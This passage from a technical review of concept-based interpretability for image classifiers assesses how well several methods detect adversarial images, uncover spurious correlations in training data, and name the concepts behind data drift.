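The test probably overstates how well the detector works. The detector learned from the same eight attacks used to test it, so the results do not show how it would handle a new one. Li and colleagues also seem to have sorted the adversarial images by the class of the original photograph. If so, the banana detector compared the effect of banana concepts on the "banana" output in clean photographs with their effect on some other output in attacked ones. Those effects should differ even without an attack. The owner of a deployed model would also know only the predicted class, not the original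 one.

### Undecided concept scores

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen et al., 2025) measures the presence of concepts instead of the model's sensitivity to them. It reserves some of a sparse autoencoder's features for concepts that a person has chosen, such as "beard", and leaves the others free. A vision-language model labels which concepts each training image contains, and a segmentation model marks where they are. Each reserved feature gives a concept score between 0 and 1, which Ding and colleagues interpret as the probability that the network represents the concept.

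The detector uses the entropy of these scores, a measure of how undecided they are. For a single score s, the entropy is

H(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s)

The entropy of a concept score s is zero when s is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when s is 0.5. A fairly confident score of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.20. Ding and colleagues expected attacks to produce intermediate scores, so that a face is neither clearly bearded nor clearly beardless, and they flag images whose score entropy exceeds a threshold.

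They report the results as AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image has higher entropy than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The networks were a vision transformer (ViT) and a ResNet-18, and the datasets were ImageNet and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

| Detector | CelebA, ViT | CelebA, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ViT | ImageNet, ResNet-18 |
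|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-score entropy | 0.974 | 0.940 | 0.948 | 0.869 |
| VLAD | 0.901 | 0.896 | 0.876 | 0.828 |
| JPEG compression | 0.832 | 0.755 | 0.693 | 0.733 |
| Randomisation | 0.807 | 0.767 | 0.604 | 0.660 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.622 | 0.570 | 0.475 | 0.533 |
| Denoising | 0.512 | 0.515 | 0.532 | 0.672 |
| Pixel deflection | 0.501 | 0.493 | 0.493 | 0.493 |

Entropy did best in every column, but most of the methods it was compared with were weak. Researchers developed JPEG compression, randomisation, denoising and pixel deflection mainly to help networks classify attacked images correctly, not to detect them. Entropy's lead over VLAD, the only strong alternative, ranges from 0.04 to 0.07.

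The entropies are less consistent than the results in the table. At the ViT layer used for detection, the mean entropy on CelebA rose from 0.223 to 0.379 under attack. On ImageNet, it fell at the first ViT layer from 0.225 to 0.171, so the attack made the scores there less uncertain. At the ResNet-18 layer used for detection on ImageNet, it rose only from 0.185 to 0.186, which makes an AUC of 0.869 surprising. Two groups with almost equal means can still be separable if their distributions have different shapes, but the means alone cannot be used to tell whether this happened here. At the same layer, clean images that the network misclassified had a mean entropy of 0.191, higher than that of the attacked images. High entropy may therefore indicate that something is wrong, but not necessarily that the model was attacked.

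Ding and colleagues also used the concept scores to find the layers that an attack disturbs most. They measured how far the distribution of scores shifted at each layer, then retrained one layer at a time on a mix of clean and adversarial images. For the ViT on CelebA, retraining the layer with the largest shift raised accuracy on adversarial images from 70.1% to 87.0%, while retraining the layer with the smallest shift raised it to 74.3%. The size of the shift did not perfectly predict the gain, since retraining the first layer raised accuracy to 87.7% even though its scores shifted less than those of the most disturbed layer. Ding and colleagues state that their goal in this experiment was not to propose a new defence.

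### A second model as a check

*What's Pulling the Strings?* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes ConceptLens, a tool that feeds the image and a sentence such as "this is an image of an airplane" to a separate vision-language model, ALBEF, instead of using activations from the attacked network. It records how well the image and sentence match, the probability ALBEF gives to "airplane" when that word is hidden, and the parts of the image ALBEF links to the word.

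From clean images alone, the tool learns the mean μ and covariance Σ of these measurements. It flags a new image with measurements z if the Mahalanobis distance

√((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

is too large, meaning that z lies far from the mean compared with the normal variation among clean images. Since the detector never trains on adversarial images, its results say more about unfamiliar attacks than Li and colleagues' results do.

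Chang and colleagues tested six kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and repeated the test with a different vision-language model, BLIP. False alarm rates for the attacks below were between 0.5% and 1.5%.

| Attack | Detected with ALBEF | Detected with BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (ε = 8/255) | 100% | 99.5% |
| PGD (ε = 8/255) | 93% | 99.5% |
| JSMA | 96.5% | 98.5% |
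| Three-pixel attack | 90% | 100% |
| C&W | 66% | 99.5% |
| DeepFool | 52.5% | 99.5% |

With ALBEF, the detector missed many C&W and DeepFool images, which differ only slightly from the originals. BLIP almost removed this weakness but needed more computation. Even a 1% false alarm rate can be a nuisance. If one photograph in 1,000 is adversarial, there will be about ten false alarms for every correct one.

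The individual concepts contributed little to detection. For airplanes, Chang and colleagues added "wings", "body" and "sky" to the sentence. Detection of DeepFool rose from 76% to 81.5%, but detection of the three-pixel attack fell from 97.5% to 89%. They concluded that the class name alone works best for detection and that finer concepts are more useful for explaining an attack.

To explain the attack, they took airplane images that FGSM had caused the network to classify as birds and compared the probabilities that ALBEF gave to each word before and after the attack. (They call these changes "concept shift", which here does not mean a change in P(y given x).) The probability of "airplane" changed slightly, and those of "body" and "sky" changed more. They infer that the attacked network relies heavily on bodies and sky to recognise airplanes. This inference is weak, because the probabilities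 come from ALBEF and the attacked network might depend on something else. A TCAV score for "sky" in the attacked network would be more direct evidence, as would its accuracy on airplanes photographed against other backgrounds.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Kim et al. and Ding et al. tested only FGSM, one of the easier attacks to detect. FGSM takes a step of fixed size even when a smaller one would fool the model, so it tends to disturb the activations more than necessary. C&W and DeepFool evaded the ALBEF version of ConceptLens a third to a half of the time, although neither was designed to do so.

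In all these experiments, including those with stronger attacks, the attacker tried only to fool the classifier, and any change in the concept measurements was a side effect. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image that gets past both. Many perturbations may produce the same wrong answer, and the attacker needs only one that the detector misses. A high AUC against FGSM means that the detector separates typical FGSM images from clean ones well, but it may miss other successful adversarial images. Mikriukov and colleagues note that many published defences remain vulnerable to attacks adapted to them. Adversarial attacks can also distort concept-based explanations, as Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attack logics, not outputs*.

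Chang and colleagues discuss such an attacker but did not test one. They argue that fooling the classifier and ConceptLens together would require a carefully balanced objective and a lot of computing time. This may be true for attackers with few resources. They also argue that attackers who see only the detector's decisions would struggle with its discontinuous boundary. This is unconvincing because the boundary is an ellipsoid, a smooth surface in the space of measurements. Chang and colleagues intend the tool for model developers, not for public release, which would help as long as its details stayed private.

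None of the four detection experiments included non-adversarial photographs taken under new conditions, such as with a different camera or in fog. These photographs could also have unusual concept scores, which would trigger a false alarm.

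## Finding spurious correlations with concepts, known and unknown

Fog or a new camera can cause a model to make mistakes even if nobody attacks it. The model's owner then wants to know what the mistakes have in common. A person looking through the pictures may notice if most of them show ducks in forests. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) argues that this kind of inspection is mostly guesswork and proposes searching a concept bank for the cause.

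### The change that would correct a mistake

The conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE) method takes one misclassified image and searches for a small change in its concepts that would make the network classify it correctly. For a zebra misclassified as an African hunting dog, the change might be more "stripes" and less "polka dots".

For natural images they listed 170 objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blurriness. They learned a vector for each from 100 images with the concept and 100 without, and kept the 168 whose classifiers were at least 70% accurate on held-out images. CCE then searches for a list of changes w, one per concept, that minimises

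L(y, h(φ(x) + Σ wᵢdᵢcᵢ)) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂

Here h turns activations into class outputs, and L is the loss for the correct label y. The number dᵢ is the greatest distance by which any reference image lies beyond the boundary of concept i's classifier, so setting wᵢ = 1 for "snow" adds as much snow as the snowiest reference image contains. The α term penalises the total size of the changes, which pushes most of them to zero and keeps the explanation short. Abid and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 0.01.

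Without further limits, the search could add snow to a picture already full of it. CCE therefore does not add a concept that its classifier already detects in the image, or remove one that it does not detect. It also caps each addition at the largest amount in the reference images. If that maximum is 4 and an image lies at −1, on the "no snow" side of the boundary, w for snow can be at most (4 + 1)/4 = 1.25. After each gradient step, the algorithm resets any value outside its limits to the nearest permitted one. One image takes less than 0.3 seconds on an ordinary processor.

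To test CCE, Abid and colleagues trained 20 classifiers to distinguish five animals, planting one correlation in each classifier's training data. In one training set, every dog was in snow. They then collected 50 misclassified images per classifier that showed the animal without the correlated concept. CCE ranked the missing concept in its top three for 95% of these mistakes on average, compared with 4% for a control model without the planted correlation, so the concept's absence from the images does not by itself explain CCE's result.

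A simpler version that tries one concept at a time reached 91%. Ranking concepts by the image's sensitivity, as defined for TCAV, found the planted concept for only 0.3% of mistakes. This gap is puzzling because only a linear layer follows the activations used, so the two rankings should be fairly similar.

CCE's success rate is less informative about the cause of each mistake than it seems. One classifier, whose training images showed elephants only near buildings, recognised 82% of elephants with a building and 72% without, on 50 images of each. Many of the mistakes without a building would therefore probably have happened with one too, yet CCE returned "building" for every one of them. CCE finds a change that would help, and adding a building helps this classifier recognise an elephant that it missed for some other reason. For dogs in snow, the helpful change and the cause of the mistake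 hardly differ, since accuracy fell from 76% with snow to 12% without it.

The planted correlations were also perfect at first. When Abid and colleagues weakened them, CCE still found the planted concept for most mistakes in the median scenario, as long as at least about 20% of the class's training images contained it.

### Skin and chest images

Abid and colleagues tested conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE) on a classifier of 114 skin conditions, adding eight concepts to the concept bank, including "dark skin type", "skin hair" and several kinds of blur. The training data for allergic contact dermatitis contained 259 images of the lightest skin types and 24 of the darkest. In 23 of 24 misclassified test images of this condition on dark skin, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts whose removal would do most to correct the prediction. For other images, the top concepts were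 blur, hair or a camera too far from the skin, and a dermatologist found these explanations plausible. CCE also sometimes returned "water" or "ashcan", which Abid and colleagues attribute to textures that resemble something relevant on skin.

The chest X-ray test used a real change of hospital. A model trained to detect a collapsed lung in frontal images from the US National Institutes of Health was tested on images from Stanford, some of them taken from the side. CCE gave "lateral view" the most negative value of any concept in all 150 sampled side views that the model misclassified.

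Both results fit what the researchers knew about the data, but they are weaker evidence that CCE can distinguish concepts that cause errors from those that are merely present, because the limits allow it to remove only concepts that are present. For a side view, CCE can choose only among "lateral view" and the other concepts the classifiers detect, which excludes most of the bank. A comparison with side views that the model classified correctly would have been informative. Abid and colleagues also had reason to think that "dark skin type" and "lateral view" might matter when they added them to the bank.

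They also repeated the animal experiments after deleting the planted concept from the bank. When the classifier had seen dogs only with beds, the top five suggestions were "sofa", "dog", "bedclothes", "muzzle" and "headboard", which would lead most people to the bed. When it had seen dogs only in snow, they were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight". Someone who already suspected snow could see why "mountain" was there, but anyone else could as easily start investigating vehicles.

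### Concepts whose effect varies between groups of images

CCE requires correctly labeled images on which the correlation no longer holds. In *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) instead look for the correlation in the training data and try to remove it during training. Their method, DISC, assumes that a spurious concept helps in only some parts of the data. A bed may help to identify cats photographed indoors but not cats in a garden, whereas a cat's shape helps in both places.

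DISC first trains an ordinary classifier and uses its activations and predictions to divide each class into clusters. It then combines one cluster from every class into an "environment", which might contain indoor cats and outdoor dogs. For each environment, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights and takes its dot product with each concept vector. The result measures how strongly the concept is associated with each class in that environment.

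The search last takes the class with the strongest overall tie to a concept and computes the variance of that tie across environments. If the tie between the concept "bed" and the class "cat" is 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 in three environments, the variance is 0.13. Values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 for the concept "cat shape" have a variance of 0.002, so DISC would treat "bed" as the more suspicious concept. Wu and colleagues call this variance "concept sensitivity", but it differs from the sensitivity in TCAV.

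DISC weakens the spurious correlation by blending pictures of beds into photographs of dogs and keeping the label "dog". It chooses concept pictures in proportion to their variance, and recalculates the variances in each pass through the training data because the model may learn a new shortcut after losing an old one. The concept bank has 224 concepts, each with 200 pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion.

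Wu and colleagues compared DISC with 12 other training methods. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group of images (such as waterbirds on land), except for the skin-lesion dataset ISIC, for which it gives the AUC.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best other method | DISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 62.1% | 66.0% | 73.5% |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 90.6% | 88.7% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 32.3% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
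| ISIC (skin lesions) | 36.4% | 45.5% | 55.1% |

The gain on MetaShift is substantial. On ISIC, a test designed to be hard, the improvement of 9.6 points leaves DISC only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. On Waterbirds, Wu and colleagues also gave extra weight to the rare groups, so that result depended on knowing which birds were on which background.

DISC often found concepts that were close to the actual spurious features but did not match them. The ISIC images contain rulers, ink marks and gel bubbles, none of which were in the concept bank. DISC's top three concepts were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained", and Wu and colleagues show that the network's activations for stripes and rulers are similar. When they deleted "bamboo" and "forest" from the bank for Waterbirds, the top concepts for landbirds changed from "bamboo", "forests" and "flowerpot" to "canopy", "ground" and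 "plant", and worst-group accuracy fell by 0.9 points. A similar test on MetaShift was rather lenient, since they deleted "bed" but kept "bedrooms".

Variation between environments is also an imperfect sign that a concept is spurious. Whiskers are a real feature of cats, but their usefulness varies too, because they are visible in close-ups and invisible from across a garden. And if every cat in the training data is on a bed, DISC can't identify the bed as spurious, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because the bed is as constant as the cat.

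### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what they were looking for or had a concept bank that contained something like it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, tested what happens when researchers have neither. They imagine an engineer who receives a model trained to detect arthritis in knee X-rays, which a hospital plans to use. She does not know that the model relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the images.

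They built such models for three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading knee arthritis, and recognising ten dog breeds. For each task, they changed the training images of one class by adding a small text tag, adding vertical stripes, or blurring the background. For example, every hand X-ray in the "pre-puberty" class had the tag "MGH".

A model trained on such data may not use the tag, so Adebayo and colleagues measure its reliance on the tag with a "spurious score". They add the tag to untagged images that the model does not classify as "pre-puberty". The score is the fraction of these images that the model then classifies as "pre-puberty". They call a model "spurious" if its score is above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if its score is below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. This test is stricter than the caption experiment used for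 TCAV because it shows that adding the signal changes the model's prediction.

They then compared explanations of spurious and normal models in three ways:

- The known spurious signal detection measure (K-SSD) uses a spurious model and images that contain the signal. It measures how close the explanation comes to the correct one, which names only the signal.
- The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) uses images without the signal, and measures how similar the explanations of a spurious and a normal model are. If they are very similar, someone who has only clean images gets no warning.
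- The false alarm measure (FAM) uses images with the signal and again compares the two models. High similarity suggests that the explanation points to the signal even when the model ignores it.

For TCAV on the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six regions that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints. A radiologist marked the regions, and each concept had 325 images. Adebayo and colleagues trained the linear classifiers 100 times and compared the models' concept rankings using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution.

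When they included the tag or the stripe as a concept, TCAV revealed the spurious model's reliance on it. Including the blur did not reveal reliance on the blur. When they compared only the six clinical concepts, the test found no significant difference between spurious and normal models for any of the three signals. (A test that finds no difference does not prove that there is none, but an engineer reading the chart would have had no reason to worry.)

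They also conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than saliency maps, but the support for this is harder to follow. Their test for FAM found no difference between the two models, which by the measure's definition would suggest many false alarms. The conclusion seems to rest instead on a separate comparison of mean scores for the normal models. The weakness of saliency maps is clearer, since the maps of normal models also tended to highlight the tag.

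### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then tested explanations on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: saliency maps made with SmoothGrad, TCAV scores, or a list of the training images that had most influenced a prediction. One group knew that the model might rely on a spurious signal, while the blinded group did not. All participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

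| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, told | Spurious model, blinded | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had TCAV scores and knew about possible spurious signals gave the spurious model a negative median rating. TCAV had some effect on blinded participants, who gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people without explanations. But a rating of 3 is lukewarm and would probably not stop a hospital from installing the model. Since TCAV also detected only visible signals in the earlier tests, it helped only when the signal was visible and the user knew about it.

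### Why an unnamed concept stays hidden

This is because the analyst computes each concept's TCAV score separately, and can't compute a score for "tag" without first collecting pictures of tags.

A model that relies on a spurious correlation can still have normal scores for other concepts. Suppose the last layer has three neurons, the vector for "wrist" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "tag" is (0, 0, 1). A normal model computes its "pre-puberty" output with the weights (2, 1, 0), and a spurious model uses (2, 1, 5). Both models have a sensitivity of 2 to the wrist, but the sensitivity to the tag is 0 in the normal model and 5 in the spurious one. An analyst would find this difference only by testing for tags.

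A related concept might reveal that a model relies on the tag. If "printed text" has the vector (0, 0.6, 0.8), its sensitivity rises from 0.6 in the normal model to 4.6 in the spurious one. But both values are positive, so the TCAV score is 1 for both models and doesn't show the increase. CCE and DISC use magnitudes, which helps explain why deleting "bed" from their banks led them to identify "headboard" or "bedrooms" instead. This requires a bank that contains a concept close to the missing one, and a list of bones and joints contains nothing close to a hospital tag.

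A spurious correlation may be unknown to the analyst but covered by the concept bank, or it may be missing from the bank as well. With a broad bank, an analyst who never thought of snow can still find it because "snow" is on the list. Abid and colleagues and Wu and colleagues showed that this works fairly well for everyday scenes. Signals missing from the bank are harder to find, and Adebayo and colleagues tested this case. They are more likely in specialised images, since an off-the-shelf list of concepts such as sofas, beds and bamboo covers little of what might mislead a model on X-rays.

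Missing the blur is a different kind of failure, because the researchers tested for it and TCAV still did not detect it. They do not establish why. A concept vector may capture a blurred background poorly, or the network may use the blur in a way that a single direction does not describe.

### Whether the explanations contain the information

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut even if people fail to see it. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the model behind it is spurious or normal. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

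For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each type and tested it on the other 60 models.

Every type of explanation scored above 0.5. Saliency maps scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one dataset and at least 0.99 on the other, and lists of influential training images scored between 0.68 and 0.89. Concept-based explanations did worst in five of the six comparisons, with scores from 0.57 to 0.74. They came from a method called CME, not TCAV. CME uses a network's activations to predict which concepts an image contains.

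The concept method still scored between 0.56 and 0.65 on images without the artefact and from classes unrelated to it, although Cardozo and colleagues could think of no clear reason why its output should differ between the models. They suggest that learning a shortcut for one class changes how a network extracts features for others.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. Adebayo and colleagues measured whether explanations look different enough to alert someone who does not know what to look for, while Cardozo and colleagues measured whether a trained classifier can detect any difference at all. Their classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models with exactly the same shortcut, so the signal was unknown only in the sense that it had no name. The engineer with the knee X-rays has only one model, and she would already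 have to know about the hospital tag to train 70 models that rely on it.

The one real disagreement is over whether clean images reveal anything. Adebayo and colleagues found no significant difference between TCAV rankings on clean images, but the scores above 0.5 suggest that clean images can be informative, at least for toy shapes and a different concept method. Cardozo and colleagues themselves write that people often cannot perceive the information, which is consistent with the blinded study.

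### Automatic discovery

When nobody has named the concept, an algorithm can find concepts for people to name afterwards. Adebayo and colleagues tried this with ACE, a 2019 method that cuts images into segments, groups similar ones and computes a TCAV score for each group. ACE can find only what its segmentation separates from the rest of the image. The segmentation isolated the tag in 25% of the images and did not work for the stripe or the blur.

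Much of the work from 2025 still relied on prior knowledge of the spurious correlation. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) selects features to suppress by comparing images with and without the spurious attribute, which requires labels for that attribute. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports finding the spurious feature in all seven ImageNet classes it examined, but earlier research had already described those correlations, and the analysis for each class started from an image that showed the feature.

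*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the engineer's situation. Its method needs a trained model and a set of images with ordinary class labels, and nobody has to say what the shortcut might be. For each class, the method cuts images into patches and splits the patches' activations into ten recurring directions, or concepts. It then examines the model's mistakes. For a waterbird misclassified as a landbird, it moves the activations one step along the gradient towards the correct answer and records which of the ten concepts this step switches on. For a landbird misclassified as a waterbird, it records which "waterbird" concepts the step switches off.

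A concept's score is the average of two net shares: how often the step switches the concept on for missed waterbirds, and how often it switches the concept off for false waterbirds. The reasoning is that a missed waterbird still has webbed feet, so the model probably lacks evidence of water. But if reeds half hide the bird, the model may lack evidence of the bird itself.

On Waterbirds, concepts with scores above 0.55 consistently corresponded to backgrounds, and a separate image classifier assigned them words such as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" and "sea" for waterbirds. Removing these concepts from the activations raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts lowered it slightly, to 43.7%.

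The results were less clear for classifying hair as blond or non-blond in celebrity photographs, where the planted shortcut is gender. The flagged concepts had a correlation of only 0.16 with gender, compared with 0.12 for the others, and seemed to represent the length and shape of hair. Removing them still raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. These concepts may be part of a real shortcut that the dataset's labels do not describe, or they may be local signs of gender, which are spread over the whole face and hard to capture in patches.

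The method depends on the model's mistakes, and Vitry and colleagues say it is most informative when there are enough of them. If every pre-puberty image in the available data has a hospital tag and no other image does, the tag never causes a mistake, so the gradients of the model's mistakes reveal little about it. Wu and colleagues faced the same limit with images in which cats were always on beds. Someone has to supply images that break the correlation, such as X-rays from another hospital, but they don't necessarily need to know which correlation the images break.

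Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) looked for spurious correlations in audio classifiers without relying on the classifiers' mistakes. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, they trained classifiers on recordings in which a target sound always occurred with another, such as applause with laughter. Their program silences parts of a recording to find the moments that matter most to the classifier. Six audio-language models describe only those moments, and a language model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings into a few concepts. A concept counts if at least three of the six models support it.

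Each recall figure below is the average of the classifier's success rates on the target class and on all other sounds. A clear drop in recall when the planted sound is absent shows that the classifier had learned to rely on it.

| Target and planted sound | Recall with planted sound | Recall without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | male speech, car engine |
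| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The program clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts but described the wind vaguely as "continuous sound". It correctly found no clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned to use the clock. One of the six audio-language models identified all four shortcuts on its own, so the vote that filters out invented sounds probably also filtered out the wind.

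Bolaños and colleagues knew which sounds they had planted when they judged the output. Someone without that knowledge would also have had to assess "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion", which the program reported for an applause classifier trained without laughter. The program had mislabeled a burst of clapping as "explosion", but the crowd noise was real and may be a shortcut that nobody planted.

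Finding a concept in the data also does not show that the model uses it. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a system that generated phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" for skin images without being given the names of any artefacts. The phrases fit the coloured stickers that appear mostly next to harmless lesions. To test whether the classifier relied on the stickers, the researchers inserted them into images of melanomas that it had classified correctly, and 74.9% of its answers became wrong. After they filtered the training images by concept and retrained the classifier, the figure was 59.9%. However, they used labels for the stickers to decide which concepts to filter, so only the discovery was automatic, not the diagnosis. *UNMASK* (2026) also separates these steps for text classifiers, first discovering possible shortcuts and then checking them using rewritten texts.

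*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to automate the judgement as well. It defines a spurious concept as one that the model relies on but that rarely occurs with the class in unbiased data, and searches a network's learned features for such concepts. It illustrates the search with two ImageNet classes, "freight car" and "hummingbird", which are too few to estimate how often the rule misses a shortcut or flags a harmless feature. The rule also depends on unbiased data, which is difficult to obtain.

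Other results from 2026 suggest that success depends heavily on the shortcut. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found that SpRAy, which clusters saliency maps to reveal different ways a model reaches its answers, had difficulty with complex features and with datasets where exceptions to the correlation were very rare. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that sparse autoencoders are promising when the spurious feature is simple but often find nothing on data unlike the training data.

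Automatic discovery therefore weakens the result of Adebayo and colleagues but does not overturn it. An analyst no longer has to think of the background or the laughter in advance if the signal occupies its own part of the image or recording and suitable data are available. None of the newer tests includes a signal without an outline, like the blurred background that TCAV missed even when an analyst tested for it.

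A person also has to recognise a shortcut in the list of discovered concepts, and none of these tests repeated the blinded study to measure how often people do. In the user study for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), the instructions explained spurious correlations with the example of wolves in snow, and the researchers had added likely shortcuts to one of the concept banks. Its participants were therefore in much the same position as those whom Adebayo and colleagues had warned. *When more precision is worse* (2026) is less encouraging about people in general, because its participants did not seem to care whether a concept-based explanation showed that an AI had used the background of a scene.

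## Detecting data drift and naming the concepts that moved

Most of the searches for shortcuts began with labelled images or a model's known mistakes. The owner of a deployed bird classifier may have only a growing collection of new, unlabelled photographs, but can still check whether these resemble the training photographs and, if not, how they differ.

By 2021, researchers could detect a difference between source and target data fairly well but could say little about what had changed. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several detectors with the same basic design. Tests on thousands of pixels at once are weak, so a detector first reduces each image to a short list of numbers. A two-sample test then checks whether the lists from source and target images could plausibly come from the same distribution.

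The numbers can come from a general compression method such as principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which images vary most, or from the outputs of a classifier trained on the source data. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) introduced the second approach, called black box shift detection (BBSD). Rabanser and colleagues found that BBSD worked best overall on small images of digits and everyday objects. But a change in class outputs can show only that the classifier now predicts "waterbird" more often, for example, and not whether the cause is the birds, the backgrounds or the camera.

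To describe a shift, Rabanser and colleagues trained another classifier to tell source images from target images, and picked out the target images it classified most confidently. A person then had to look through these images and guess what they had in common.

### A test for each concept

Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *Failing Conceptually*, replaced the class outputs with predicted concepts. Their method, Concept Bottleneck Shift Detection (CBSD), has five steps:

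1. Train a network on source images to predict each concept, such as an object's size or horizontal position. This requires concept labels for the source images only.
2. Run held-out source images and the new target images through the network.
3. For each concept, compare the two sets of predictions with a statistical test.
4. Correct for the number of tests, and report a shift if at least one concept has changed significantly.
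5. Rank the concepts by how much they changed.

One version of CBSD uses the network's predicted probabilities, which are usually compared with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. Its statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of source objects but 70% of target objects are below a certain size, and no other size gives a bigger gap, the statistic is 0.40. Another version keeps only the most probable value of each concept and compares the counts with a chi-squared test.

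Testing 20 unchanged concepts at the 5% level would produce one false alarm on average, so the Bonferroni correction divides that level by the number of tests.

For the ranking, Wijaya and colleagues define the concept shift score of concept i as

score of i = tᵢ / (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₖ)

where t₁ to tₖ are the test statistics of the k concepts.

Suppose an owner compares 500 source images with 500 target images using four concepts. Each test then has a significance level of α = 0.05/4 = 0.0125. With n source and m target images, the KS statistic has to exceed approximately

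√(−ln(α/2)/2) × √((n + m)/(nm)) = 1.59 × 0.063 ≈ 0.10

| Concept | KS statistic | Above 0.10? | Concept shift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.40 | yes | 0.80 |
| Shape | 0.05 | no | 0.10 |
| Horizontal position (x) | 0.03 | no | 0.06 |
| Vertical position (y) | 0.02 | no | 0.04 |

CBSD detects a shift and attributes it to scale. The other three statistics are small enough to be due to chance, since two samples of this size from the same distribution typically differ by about 0.05.

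The concept shift scores always sum to one, so scale would get a score of 0.50 even if nothing had changed and the statistics were 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The scores also depend on the number of concepts in the list. Adding 96 unchanged concepts, each with a statistic of about 0.05, would reduce the score for scale from 0.80 to below 0.08. The statistic for scale would still easily exceed the test's threshold, which would rise only to about 0.13.

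More seriously, the ranking can't reveal a change in a concept that isn't on the list. If the new images were all red instead of white and the list did not include colour, the four scores would still sum to one, and one of those four concepts would still rank first.

### Sprites and coloured shapes

Wijaya and colleagues tested CBSD on two sets of computer-generated images. The dSprites images show a white square, ellipse or heart on black, with varying scale, rotation and position. The 3dshapes images show a coloured object in a coloured room. Each image was generated from known properties, which also served as the concepts.

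On dSprites, the classifier's task was to name the shape. Wijaya and colleagues changed the target images, for instance by removing most images of one class, favouring certain sizes or positions, or adding noise. They use "concept shift" to mean a change in how often a concept's values occur, not a change in P(y | x). They repeated the tests with between 10 and 10,000 target images.

Both CBSD and BBSD detected the removal of images of one class, while PCA did not. For moderate changes in scale or position, the version of BBSD that used only the predicted class never detected the shift, and the version that used class probabilities did so only in some cases with many target images. CBSD detected these changes and ranked the correct concept highest. It also named "x" and "y" when the objects were moved within the picture.

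Wijaya and colleagues attribute BBSD's failure to the classifier's training. Training a network only to name the shape does little to preserve information about size or position in its outputs. This is a weakness if the owner wants to detect changes in the data, but less so if they care only about the classifier. If objects move to the left and the class outputs stay the same, the move has probably done little harm. CBSD's alarm doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

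On held-out dSprites images, the concept predictor was 100% accurate for shape and scale and 87–88% for position, but only 52% for rotation. Guessing among the 40 possible rotations would give 2.5%, and some of the errors are probably unavoidable because a square looks almost the same after a quarter turn. A weak predictor should not cause extra false alarms when nothing has changed, since it makes the same kinds of mistakes on both sets of images. However, it may miss a real change in rotation or react to something else.

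Gaussian noise, for example, is not on the list of concepts and does not change an object's size or angle, but it shifted the predictions for every concept, most of all "scale" and "rotation". An owner who trusted the ranking would look for larger or tilted objects instead of a faulty camera sensor.

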